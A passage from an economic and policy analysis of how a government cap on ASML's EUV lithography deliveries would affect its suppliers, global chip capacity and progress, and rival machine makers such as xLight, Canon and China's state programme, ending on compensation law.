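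VDL and similar companies can use much of their equipment for other industries, or for ASML's DUV machines. Smaller workshops that had borrowed to expand production of a single EUV part could be in more danger. Zeiss lists the failure of firms further up its supply chain among its risks, and one such failure could delay even the machines that a cap allowed. A large company can guard against this by stocking more parts or testing a second supplier, but both cost money.

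ASML already helps to finance Zeiss, partly through a loan. At the end of September 2025, Zeiss also had €1.7bn of current liabilities, mainly prepayments and deferred income from ASML and other customers. Trumpf held €218m in advance payments from all its customers. Such payments help a supplier while orders grow, because they arrive before the supplier has to pay for the work. When orders fall, the supplier uses up the old payments and receives fewer new ones, so the money could run out just when Zeiss or Trumpf needed it.

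ASML could instead pay suppliers to keep capacity they were not using. In the middle case of the optics example, Zeiss would lose €30m that would have gone towards its fixed costs and profit for every set it did not sell, or about €1bn a year if sales fell from 65 to 32. ASML would still earn €13.4–14.5bn before tax if a cap halved deliveries, so covering Zeiss's whole loss would take about 7% of its pre-tax profit. ASML would have good reason to cover at least part of it, because it cannot build EUV machines without Zeiss and would need the same people again if the cap ended. It would have less reason to support smaller suppliers that other companies could replace, and those suppliers would be the most likely to need public help.

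## How fewer machines would affect chip progress

Within a few years, a cap would leave chipmakers with less capacity to make chips at existing nodes, such as 3 nm and 2 nm. A freeze at the 2026 delivery rate would leave about 12% fewer EUV machines in use at the end of 2028 than ASML plans. Over a decade or more, new nodes could also arrive later, because chipmakers would have fewer of the machines that print finer patterns and ASML would have less reason to develop better ones. That delay is much harder to estimate, but EUV itself arrived more than a decade late, and chips kept improving in the meantime at a higher cost.

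Most of the world's chips do not need EUV. Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, a presentation to ASML's investors, put world demand for 2025 at 11.2 million wafers a month. Logic chips at 7 nm and below accounted for 0.7 million of these and DRAM for 1.7 million. Only these two groups use EUV, and not for every wafer, so at least 79% of wafers do not need it.

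### How much capacity would be missing

Chipmakers will have about 350 EUV machines at the end of 2026 if they retire none. A cap on deliveries would limit only how fast that number grows.

| Cap from January 2027 | EUV machines in use at the end of 2028 | Shortfall against ASML's July plan |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | about 545 | none |
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | about 480 | 12% |
| Return to the 2025 rate | about 440 | 19% |
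| Cut to half the 2026 rate | about 415 | 24% |
| Full stop | about 350 | 36% |

The undelivered machines would have been faster than the average machine in use, so the loss of capacity would be somewhat larger than these percentages. Upgrades to existing scanners would offset part of that loss.

Even if EUV deliveries stopped completely, chipmakers could print as many wafers as in 2026 if they kept making the same chips. But each new node needs more EUV exposures per wafer. According to the industry site SemiWiki, 5 nm logic uses a little over ten EUV layers and 3 nm logic uses about 20. Harchandani expects advanced logic to average 25–30 exposures per wafer in 2030, up from 19–21 in 2025, and DRAM to average 7–10, up from 5. These forecasts count one High-NA exposure as two low-NA exposures.

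A fixed number of machines running at the same speed would print 20% fewer wafers if each wafer needed 25 exposures instead of 20, and a third fewer if each needed 30. Each wafer would hold more transistors, though, so the total computing power that factories produce could still grow.

### What one undelivered machine would have printed

The number of wafers that a missing machine would have supported depends on its real output and on the chips it would have made:

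wafer starts a month = wafers per hour × share of time in use × 730 hours / EUV exposures per wafer

A machine that can process 230 wafers an hour and runs 60% of the time makes about 100,000 exposures a month. The table compares this with a pessimistic case, in which the machine averages 40 wafers an hour over the whole month, and an optimistic case, in which it runs 80% of the time.

| Type of wafer | Average of 40 an hour | 230 an hour, 60% of the time | 230 an hour, 80% of the time |
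|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 5 exposures | 5,800 | 20,100 | 26,900 |
| DRAM, 10 exposures | 2,900 | 10,100 | 13,400 |
| Logic, 20 exposures | 1,500 | 5,000 | 6,700 |
| Logic, 30 exposures | 1,000 | 3,400 | 4,500 |

The pessimistic case has some support. By early 2022, ASML had shipped 136 EUV machines, which had exposed about 70 million wafers, SemiWiki reports. If those machines had been in use for two years on average, each exposed only about 29 wafers an hour, though many were early models or were used for research. A separate analysis on SemiWiki concludes that EUV machines either stand idle more than 60% of the time or often average fewer than 40 wafers an hour. One reason is that ASML rates its machines at a fixed dose of light, and chipmakers that use more light to avoid random defects need longer exposures.

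Harchandani's figures suggest higher output. If all advanced logic wafers had 20 EUV exposures in 2025 and all DRAM wafers had five, chipmakers would have needed 22.5 million exposures a month. That is 110 an hour for each of the roughly 280 machines in use at the end of that year. The true figure is lower because some of those wafers used no EUV. The middle column is therefore reasonable for a new, fast machine but may be too high for the average one.

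A freeze would leave chipmakers about 64 machines short by the end of 2028. At the middle rate, the world would make about 180,000 fewer logic wafers and 310,000 fewer DRAM wafers a month, each about 14% of the demand that Harchandani's forecast implies for 2028. These estimates assume that logic makers would have received two-thirds of the missing machines and DRAM makers the rest, and that each logic wafer needs 24 exposures and each DRAM wafer seven.

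The loss would be smaller if something other than EUV machines limited production. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists memory and packaging alongside logic chips as bottlenecks for China's AI industry. A shortage of memory or packaging could also leave logic capacity unused in other countries.

### How chipmakers would divide the machines

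In July, ASML (2026) told investors that its customers were adding capacity at 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm for AI products, rapidly increasing 2 nm production for high-performance computing and mobile devices, and planning for 1.4 nm. Under a cap, all these nodes would compete with DRAM for a limited number of EUV exposures.

The shortage would probably affect the newest nodes first. ASML recommends its older NXE:3400C for 7 nm and 5 nm, the NXE:3600D for 5 nm and 3 nm, and the NXE:3800E for 2 nm. A cap would limit only new machines, which are best suited to 2 nm. Chipmakers could move less demanding layers to older scanners and keep the newest for the layers that need them.

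A shortage of EUV machines could also make an older node more profitable than a newer one. Suppose a chipmaker earns €6,000 on a 5 nm wafer with ten EUV exposures and €9,000 on a 3 nm wafer with 20, after all other costs. It would prefer the 3 nm wafer if factory space limited its output. If EUV exposures were the limit, it would prefer the 5 nm wafer, which earns €600 per exposure instead of €450. Customers who needed 3 nm chips could reverse this by paying more. Buyers of AI processors might do so, while makers of cheaper products stayed on older nodes for longer.

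Chipmakers could move some layers back to immersion DUV machines. At N7+, TSMC's 7 nm version and its first node with EUV, four or five EUV layers replaced about 10–12 DUV exposures, according to siliconmatter in *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*. Tom's Hardware reports that a current immersion machine processes 295 wafers an hour. If it also runs 60% of the time, two such machines could replace one EUV machine on such layers.

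At €80m each, two immersion DUV machines would cost less than one EUV machine. But a chipmaker would also need more masks, etching equipment and factory space, and would lose more chips to defects. Replacing the 45 EUV machines that a freeze would block in 2028 would take about 85 immersion machines, almost all the extra output ASML hopes to achieve by then. Makers of car and industrial chips also use DUV machines, so they could have to wait longer for theirs.

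### How the industry managed while EUV was late

Engineers have wrongly predicted the end of DUV lithography before. David Attwood of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recalls in *Hiroo Kinoshita*, SPIE's profile of the EUV pioneer, that 193 nm light looked like the last step for DUV in the early 1990s. The industry's roadmap at the time forecast that chipmakers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005. The EUV LLC consortium aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004 (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*), and Intel planned to introduce EUV at the 65 nm node, around 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014).

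EUV entered mass production only in 2019, at 7 nm (Yen, in *EUV lithography*). This was about 13–15 years later than those early plans had projected, and chipmakers had by then gone through half a dozen nodes without it. As late as 2012, TSMC's European president said the company would have to use EUV after 20 nm, New Electronics reports. TSMC instead found ways to continue with immersion lithography.

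The Rayleigh formula explains part of this success. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for a dense pattern of lines. A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so 193 nm light cannot print such lines narrower than about 48 nm. Immersion in water raised the aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to about 36 nm.

Multi-patterning places lines closer together than a single exposure can. In its simplest form, the factory prints every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another. In a more precise version, it prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. This leaves two narrow walls of film in place of each line, and repeating the process leaves four.

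### What multi-patterning cost

Extra patterning adds work to every wafer. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV, nearly four times as many. The figures siliconmatter gives for TSMC imply about 2.4 times as many. The two estimates may cover different layers, and ASML has an interest in a high figure.

More steps mean more chances to ruin a chip. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, 91% of chips would survive nine steps but only 71% would survive 34. This is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty.

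The extra steps also take time. If each adds a day, 25 of them delay a wafer by almost a month. This slows production and slows development even more, because engineers often have to wait for one batch of test wafers before they can improve the next.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already faces these costs. In 2022 it sold 7 nm chips made without EUV machines, and it is now developing a 5 nm process. The American Enterprise Institute's paper estimates that this process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with as few as 20% of chips usable. It also estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. SMIC does not publish these figures, and the paper argues for stricter export controls.

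Intel's experience with 10 nm suggests that having fewer EUV machines could lengthen chip development. AnandTech's *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the number of mask steps rose sharply at Intel's 14 nm node and that 10 nm then took longer to develop than earlier nodes. Intel had planned its first 10 nm processors for 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019.

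Multi-patterning contributed to the delay of Intel's 10 nm node, but Intel had also chosen an ambitious density target and introduced new materials at the same time. TSMC began mass production of its comparable 7 nm node in 2018, also without EUV. Intel's delay therefore shows that multi-patterning makes a difficult node riskier, but not that chipmakers needed EUV to reach it.

### Why a cap could be harder to work around

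When EUV was late, chipmakers used immersion machines instead, which no government limited. If a cap delayed High-NA EUV, chipmakers would have to expose the finest layers twice on low-NA machines, which the cap would also limit.

A delay to new machines would also reduce capacity. At the middle of Harchandani's forecast range for 2030, an advanced logic wafer needs the equivalent of 27.5 low-NA exposures. He expects five High-NA exposures to replace ten of these, leaving 17.5 for low-NA machines. Without High-NA, the low-NA machines would have to make all 27.5, so the same number of them could print 36% fewer wafers.

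High-NA could therefore ease a freeze, but not a full stop, which would leave chipmakers with too few of the machines for mass production.

The loss of hyper-NA would come later and might be easier to manage. If ASML never built it, chipmakers could still reach finer patterns by printing the finest layers twice with High-NA machines, but this multi-patterning would add steps, defects and development time. EUV's history suggests that progress would become slower and more expensive rather than stop. We can't estimate the size of the effect from that history, because nobody knows how quickly chips would have improved if EUV had arrived in 2005.

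### Other ways to make better chips

Chipmakers have several ways to improve chips without printing finer patterns, but most of them still use EUV capacity.

| Route | How it improves chips | Need for finer lithography | Likely effect on EUV demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | The gate surrounds the channel and reduces leakage | Not for the basic gain | Little change |
| Power from the back of the wafer | Power wires leave more room for signal wires on the front | Lower, because front wires can be further apart | May save some exposures |
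| Stacked transistors | One transistor sits above another | Lower, but layers must align very precisely | Could rise with the number of layers |
| Advanced packaging | Several chips work together in one package | None for the package | Often rises, because a product contains more chips |
| 3D NAND | Storage cells form a tall stack | Low | None |
| 3D DRAM | Memory cells also move into a stack | Disputed | Could fall |

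New transistors and back-side power delivery can improve performance even if line widths stay the same. But chipmakers usually introduce them together with denser patterns, so customers would get only part of the expected gain if patterns stopped shrinking.

Packaging can help make up for slower shrinking, but it does little to relieve a shortage of wafers. Nvidia's Ampere processor has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of DRAM chips placed on top of each other. Harchandani's summary of Nvidia's roadmap shows eight stacks for Blackwell and 12 for a later version of Rubin. Each added stack uses more DRAM wafers. Packaging can still save EUV capacity when a designer puts only the most demanding parts of a product on the newest node and makes the rest on an older one.

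Flash memory makers have gone furthest in stacking memory cells in layers instead of shrinking them. Lithography accounts for only 10–12% of the cost of the flash manufacturing process, and SemiAnalysis expects its share of equipment spending to fall below 10% later this decade. DRAM makers could also turn to stacking, but SemiAnalysis disagrees with ASML about how much lithography 3D DRAM would need. In October 2026, Bits&Chips reported that Micron would continue shrinking its DRAM and then move to a 3D design. That plan would keep Micron dependent on finer patterns for some time.

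### What the High-NA orders show

Chipmakers spent years considering whether packaging and stacking could reduce their need for High-NA. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have now set dates for using it in production. Reuters reads these commitments as a sign that the largest chipmakers still expect to need smaller features. Jos Versteeg, an analyst at the bank InsingerGilissen, said he had never doubted it "because there was no alternative".

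The commitments are better evidence than ASML's own forecasts, because carrying them out will cost the chipmakers billions of euros. But a chipmaker can also buy High-NA machines to make an existing pattern more cheaply. Storms (2025), in a talk for ASML, put the saving at 20–35% of patterning costs on critical layers. Intel's current use fits this explanation. ASML compares Intel's High-NA layers with equivalent layers printed on low-NA machines, so Intel is using the newer machines to replace older ones, not to print a smaller design.

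The orders therefore show that chipmakers value High-NA, but not how much of that value comes from shrinking features. This would matter less under a cap, because High-NA would save low-NA exposures whether or not chipmakers used it to shrink features.

### How lower research spending could slow progress

Progress in chips already requires more research every year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the rate of progress as the product of two things:

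rate of progress = number of researchers × progress per researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured the number of researchers and the progress each one made for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After roughly 45 years, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore grew by 6–7% a year, while the progress made by each one fell at about the same rate.

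If the number of researchers stopped growing and each one's contribution kept falling at that rate, progress would be half as fast after about 11 years. Over ten years, density would double 3.7 times instead of five, making chips about 13 times as dense instead of 32 times. A one-off 10% cut in research would matter less, lengthening each doubling from 2 years to 2.2.

These examples describe research across the whole industry, while a cap would affect only part of it. ASML could afford its current research budget under every cap considered here. Chipmakers, materials companies and software developers would continue their own work, and some could move researchers from lithography to packaging or transistor design. The effect on overall progress would therefore be much smaller than the effect on ASML's lithography programme, unless better lithography proved essential to the other ways of improving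 chips.

In a comment on an earlier draft of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether ideas have become harder to find. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that this takes more people. The objection changes how one should describe the trend, but it does not weaken the link to a cap, because on either view the industry needs a growing research effort to keep doubling density at the same pace.

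### What users of chips would lose

Phone makers would still get most of their components under a cap. ASML estimates that its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones. The cap would affect the main processor and memory, so new phones could cost more or improve less in speed and battery life with each generation.

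Harchandani estimates that AI servers could need about a million DRAM memory wafers a month by 2030, out of a total of 2.5 million. If the cap held back DRAM production, makers of phones, laptops and ordinary servers would have to bid against AI companies for the available supply, so a limit intended to slow AI could raise prices for other users first.

There would be fewer servers, and they would be less efficient than without a cap. Cloud companies could keep existing servers for longer, as they often do when replacements are expensive, but they would have less new capacity for websites, databases and business software as well as AI.

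Scientists who model the climate or simulate new materials use many of the same processors and memory as AI companies but usually have smaller budgets. These scientists would probably wait longer for new supercomputers or buy smaller ones. Governments could reserve some chips for research, but that would leave fewer for other customers.

Slower progress would also make each calculation use more electricity than it otherwise would. Suppose a new node cuts the electricity needed for a task by 25%. A data centre that would have used 75 megawatts with the new chips would need 100 megawatts to do the same work with the old ones. A cap could still reduce total electricity use, because companies would have fewer chips to run.

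Chip factories would face a similar trade-off. ASML has cut the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer exposure by 57% since 2018 and wants to cut it by another 30–40% over the next five to ten years. Upgrades could bring some of those savings to existing machines. But if chipmakers returned to multi-patterning, the extra exposures, etching and cleaning would increase the energy needed for each wafer.

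## Whether a cap would bring rivals to ASML

A cap would give companies and governments a reason to compete with ASML, but none of them is close to selling a comparable machine. A cap of two or three years would almost certainly end before a rival was ready. A permanent cap could eventually fail if a country outside the agreement built its own EUV machines. China has by far the largest such programme, but mainly because the export ban already stops it from buying ASML's EUV machines.

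### Why a cap might defeat itself

The argument has five steps.

1. A cap leaves some chipmakers without machines they want to buy.
2. These chipmakers offer more money for any machine that can do the same work.
3. Investors or governments fund a rival, because it would now find customers.
4. ASML improves its machines more slowly, which makes it easier to catch up with.
5. The rival sells machines outside the agreement, and chip capacity grows despite the cap.

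Chipmakers are already short of EUV machines, but an investor has to assume that ASML will catch up with demand before a new company can deliver any. Under a permanent cap, investors would no longer have to assume this.

A cap would also make customers willing to pay more for slower machines. ASML's machine exposes 230 wafers an hour and costs about €240m today. If customers pay in proportion to speed, a machine that exposes 60 is worth about €63m. If scarcity doubled the price of ASML's machine to €480m, the slower one would be worth about €125m.

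The claim that ASML would slow down is weaker, because ASML could still afford its research and a unit cap would reward it for making faster machines. However, a rival could add capacity without matching ASML's next generation. It could copy a low-NA machine, since chipmakers make their most advanced chips mainly on those.

### What a rival would need to earn

If a newcomer faced the €6bn development cost and ten-year wait assumed earlier for a new ASML generation, it would need the same €15.6bn in gross profit. At €120m of gross profit per machine, it would have to sell 130 machines. A freeze would block about 45 low-NA machines a year by 2028, so a newcomer that served all those buyers could sell 130 in three years.

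The cap would have to last until the newcomer was ready, though. If governments had a 10% chance of lifting it each year, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. A company that could sell machines only under a cap would then need the prospect of about 370 sales, more than eight years of the blocked demand, to justify the risk. If the yearly chance were 20%, it would need the prospect of more than 1,200 sales.

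Private investors are therefore unlikely to fund a complete EUV machine because of a cap alone, but a government that wants its own chip supply may not require a financial return.

### Who is trying

| Project | Method | Relation to ASML | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight, United States | Free-electron laser as a light source | Would supply it | Prototype in 2028 |
| Substrate, United States | X-ray lithography | Would replace it in its own factories | Chip production in 2028 |
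| Canon, Japan | Nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern | Could replace it on some layers | On sale since 2023 |
| Nikon, Japan | DUV immersion | Competes with its older machines | New model around 2028 |
| China's state programme | EUV, modelled on ASML's machines | Would replace it | Working chips in 2028–2030 |

The dates are the projects' own targets, except that 2030 for China comes from people close to the programme.

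### xLight and the light source

xLight wants to replace the part of ASML's machine that makes light from molten tin. A particle accelerator would bring electrons close to the speed of light and send them past a row of magnets, which make them swing from side to side and give off light. The US government has signed a final award of $150m for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*. In June 2026 the company was seeking another $350m, as reported by Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*.

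xLight would still need ASML to build the rest of the scanner. It plans to test its prototype with an ASML machine in 2028, according to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, an article on the Taiwanese financial site cnYES. Fouquet has confirmed that the two companies are working together on a demonstration, but he expects a long journey.

xLight says one accelerator, with a theoretical output of about 5 kilowatts, could supply ten to twenty scanners. If 5 kilowatts is the total, ten scanners would receive 500 watts each, less than the 600 watts of ASML's current source. xLight also has to show that an accelerator can run reliably in a chip factory, where it would need radiation shielding and megawatts of electricity. ASML has already demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in the laboratory.

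If xLight succeeded, it would leave ASML's monopoly intact but could undermine a unit cap. The company claims that its light source would raise productivity in existing American factories by 50%. A 50% gain across all of the roughly 350 EUV machines in use at the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as 175 average machines, far more than the 64 that a freeze would block by the end of 2028. A throughput cap, unlike a unit cap, would count this added capacity.

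### Substrate, Canon and Nikon

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. When it announced its technology in October 2025, it had raised about $100m and published images of features about 12 nanometres wide. It intends to make chips itself instead of selling machines, so it would compete with ASML's customers as well as ASML.

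Substrate has not yet shown a complete advanced chip, which requires dozens of precisely aligned layers, or a production speed that outsiders can check. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s, but chipmakers stayed with optical machines.

Canon's nanoimprint machine presses a patterned mask into a liquid film on the wafer and hardens the film with ultraviolet light, so it needs no projection lens. Canon funded the machine from its own business, began selling it in 2023, and delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, fine enough for 5 nm chips.

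In nanoimprint lithography, the mask touches the wafer, so it can wear out, and a speck of dirt can spoil one chip after another. Aligning many layers is also difficult. Flash memory is the most likely first use, because memory makers can build in spare cells and so tolerate more defects than processor makers can. No chipmaker appears to have adopted nanoimprint for mass production of advanced processors.

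Nikon built EUV test machines in the 2000s but gave up before the technology was ready for production. It still sells DUV immersion machines and is developing a new model that should fit more easily into factories equipped by ASML. It could benefit from an EUV cap sooner than ASML's other rivals, because chipmakers would replace some EUV exposures with immersion. But ASML ships 90% of immersion machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute, so Nikon would have to expand greatly to meet much of the extra demand.

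### China's EUV programme

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory (Potkin, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*). Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

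The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. The state runs the project, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes. Potkin gives no total budget.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The prototype is also many times larger than ASML's machine, and it contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. China could build one prototype this way but could not rely on second-hand parts to make 20 machines a year.

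In *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, Jacobs doubts that the prototype works at all and calls it a patchwork of scavenged components. Jacobs relies on an analysis by Tom's Hardware, whereas Potkin spoke to people who know the project. Jacobs and Potkin agree that the machine has made no chips.

Chinese start-ups are working on light sources as well. Langdao Silex, founded in 2024 by researchers from Tsinghua University, showed one at a trade fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026. The company says its source produces more than 15 watts and expects to bring the technology to market in three to five years. Its investors include SMIC's investment arm, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

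Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the sources in ASML's pre-production machines, which delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. Langdao seems to measure its light at the plasma, before some of it is lost on the way to the scanner, so its source may deliver less than even those did. Langdao displayed the source without switching it on, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures.

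Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7m) in November 2026, iXBT reports in *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). ASML spends about that much on research in half a day. EUVIC says its prototype can already help find defects in chips and develop light-sensitive films. Those uses need far less power than mass production and could bring in some money in the meantime.

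Researchers in South Korea doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of it being mass-produced.

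China's progress with DUV supports some of this caution. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion machines and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin). The machines still need testing, and ASML plans to deliver about 130 in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that China's leading immersion machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

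China is further along with simpler machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes dry DUV machines, which print coarser patterns than immersion machines. SMEE says these have helped produce more than 10 million wafers in total (Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*), but the world needs more than that every month.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips. At that pace, China would produce its first commercial chips with its own EUV machines in 2043. It should be faster, because it can study working machines and has hired people who built them. If China had a machine ready for chipmakers to test in 2030 and then needed the nine years ASML took after its first pre-production delivery, it would reach mass production in 2039.

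Even then, early machines would add little capacity. Twenty machines a year, each exposing 60 wafers an hour, would equal the output of about five of ASML's current model. They would offset only a ninth of the 45 machines that a freeze would block in 2028.

### How much of this effort did the ban cause?

The timing suggests that the ban mattered a great deal to China's effort to build its own EUV machine. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV exports in 2018. SMIC ordered an EUV machine that year but never received it. In 2019 China began recruiting semiconductor experts from abroad with signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). A chipmaker that could buy from ASML would have had little reason to wait for an inferior Chinese machine.

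But China wanted its own lithography industry before the ban. It founded SMEE in 2002, and by 2017 an institute in Changchun, which now works on the prototype's optics, had completed a state project on EUV technology. American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and wider chip controls in 2022 also strengthened the case for self-sufficiency. The ban probably turned a slow research effort into an urgent programme, but there is no good way to calculate how much of the change was due to it.

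Chinese chipmakers first responded by buying more of ASML's older machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese chipmakers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. Huawei is also trying to improve chips without finer lithography. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm node by 2031 through better chip design, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

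A global EUV cap would not change what Chinese chipmakers can buy from ASML, because an export ban already prevents them from getting EUV machines. A cap could make a Chinese EUV machine more profitable by raising the price of advanced chips. But the ban already provides most of the incentive to develop one, so a cap would probably speed up the Chinese programme only a little.

Extending restrictions to DUV machines could do more to bring rivals to ASML than a cap on EUV. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of the MATCH Act by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that further DUV controls could speed up China's efforts to make its own equipment. It estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. China now requires chip factories to buy at least half their equipment domestically, but it has given Samsung and SK Hynix temporary waivers to import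 DUV machines.

### What happened when China limited rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many other products. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply. That year it cut its export quota by about 40%, from roughly 50,000 tonnes to 30,000. By mid-2011, the price of neodymium oxide, which is used in strong magnets, had risen roughly tenfold outside China.

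The high prices quickly brought in competitors. The American company Molycorp restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California in 2012, and the Australian company Lynas opened a mine at Mount Weld and a processing plant in Malaysia. Manufacturers also learned to use less of the metals, and smugglers got around the quota. Prices fell sharply from late 2011.

Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, while Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders. The United States, the European Union and Japan had complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2014 that China's quotas broke its rules and rejected China's argument that they served to conserve a natural resource. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

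China's share of mining fell to about 85% by 2014 and about 60% by 2020, then rose to around 70%. Its share of refining, the hardest stage to copy, stayed close to 90%. The quotas therefore helped competitors open mines, but China kept control of refining.

Restarting a mine is much easier than creating an EUV industry. Mountain Pass had once been the world's largest rare-earth producer, and its owners knew where the ore was and how to process it. A buyer can also use neodymium from any mine if it is pure enough, while a chipmaker that switches to a new scanner has to adjust its masks, films and production steps and prove that the chips still work. EUV machines would also be harder to smuggle than rare earths, since an advanced one weighs 180 tonnes and needs regular service.

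The WTO ruling would matter if governments imposed the cap through export quotas, which trade rules generally forbid. Governments could invoke the national security exception or agree among themselves not to bring a complaint, but a country outside the agreement might still bring one.

### What keeps rivals out

ASML's strongest protection is the knowledge spread across its staff, suppliers and customers. A rival with perfect drawings of the scanner would still need people who can polish the mirrors, keep the tin droplets stable and diagnose faults. It would also need chipmakers willing to risk valuable wafers on an unproven machine.

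A severe cap could weaken that protection, because it would leave Zeiss with idle equipment and staff that a rival could use. ASML part-owns Zeiss's semiconductor unit and has close ties with Trumpf, so neither supplier is likely to sell openly to a competitor. But any engineers they dismissed could look for work elsewhere. China's prototype team already includes recently retired ASML staff.

Patents would protect ASML less against a rival in China than against one in Japan or the United States, because ASML cannot easily enforce them against a state programme that sells only at home. The earliest EUV patents have also expired, since patents generally last 20 years. In 2019 ASML won an $845m judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but according to court documents cited by Potkin, he filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with government support.

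### Rivals inside and outside the agreement

A rival inside the agreement would have much less to gain from a cap, because its machines would count toward the limit too. If governments allowed 65 machines a year and a newcomer sold ten, ASML could sell only 55, and chipmakers would receive no more machines than before. The newcomer would have to win those ten sales from ASML, as it would without a cap, although the cap would let it charge higher prices.

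If governments gave all the permits to ASML because of its past sales, they would shut out newcomers. Giving the permits to chipmakers instead would let them choose between suppliers.

The agreement would also have to cover more than EUV. A rule that counted only machines using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres would exempt Substrate's X-ray machines and Canon's nanoimprint machines. For export controls, the American Enterprise Institute recommends limits based on what a machine can do, such as how precisely it aligns layers. Governments could define a cap the same way, to include any machine that prints patterns below a certain size.

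They could also control the factories that use the machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose halting production at any chip factory that inspectors cannot track and, as a rule, refusing to transfer chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. They consider secret production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the factories are too large and complex. Barten also co-wrote the *de Volkskrant* article on ASML's exports.

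Such inspections would work against a hidden factory but not against a country that refused to join and built one openly. MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the United States and China jointly in charge. It would apply export controls to chipmaking inputs and sanctions to countries that stayed out. The draft also warns that supply chain bottlenecks are more likely to ease the longer governments wait.

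If China joined, its machines would count towards the cap, and inspectors would need access to the Shenzhen programme. China might ask for the right to buy ASML's machines in return. That right would reduce its need for a domestic supplier, but the United States would have to give up a ban it has defended since 2019.

If China stayed out of the agreement and developed its own machines on the timetable suggested by ASML's history, a permanent cap could still restrict nearly all advanced chipmaking for about a decade. After that, each Chinese machine would weaken the cap, and governments in the agreement would face growing pressure to let their own chipmakers expand.

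A freeze lasting only through 2027 and 2028 would end around the time China hopes to make its first working EUV chips. ASML could then use its spare capacity and long order book to win back customers. A private rival that had borrowed money expecting the scarcity to last could go bankrupt, as the rare-earth miner Molycorp did in 2015 after rare-earth prices fell.

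## Whether ASML would be owed compensation

ASML would probably receive little for a freeze, because European courts rarely compensate a company for growth that a government prevents. It would have a stronger claim if a cap cut deliveries sharply at short notice, and the strongest if a full stop cancelled signed orders and left new buildings without a use. No court is known to have judged a cap like this, so the closest guidance comes from disputes over coal, nuclear power and other restricted industries.

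The answer also depends on who imposes the cap, because a Dutch minister, the Dutch parliament, the EU and the United States would each face different compensation rules.

### Using export licences as a cap

ASML already needs the Dutch government's permission to export EUV machines. The EU's dual-use regulation controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list, as worded in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), covers scanners with a light source below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV.

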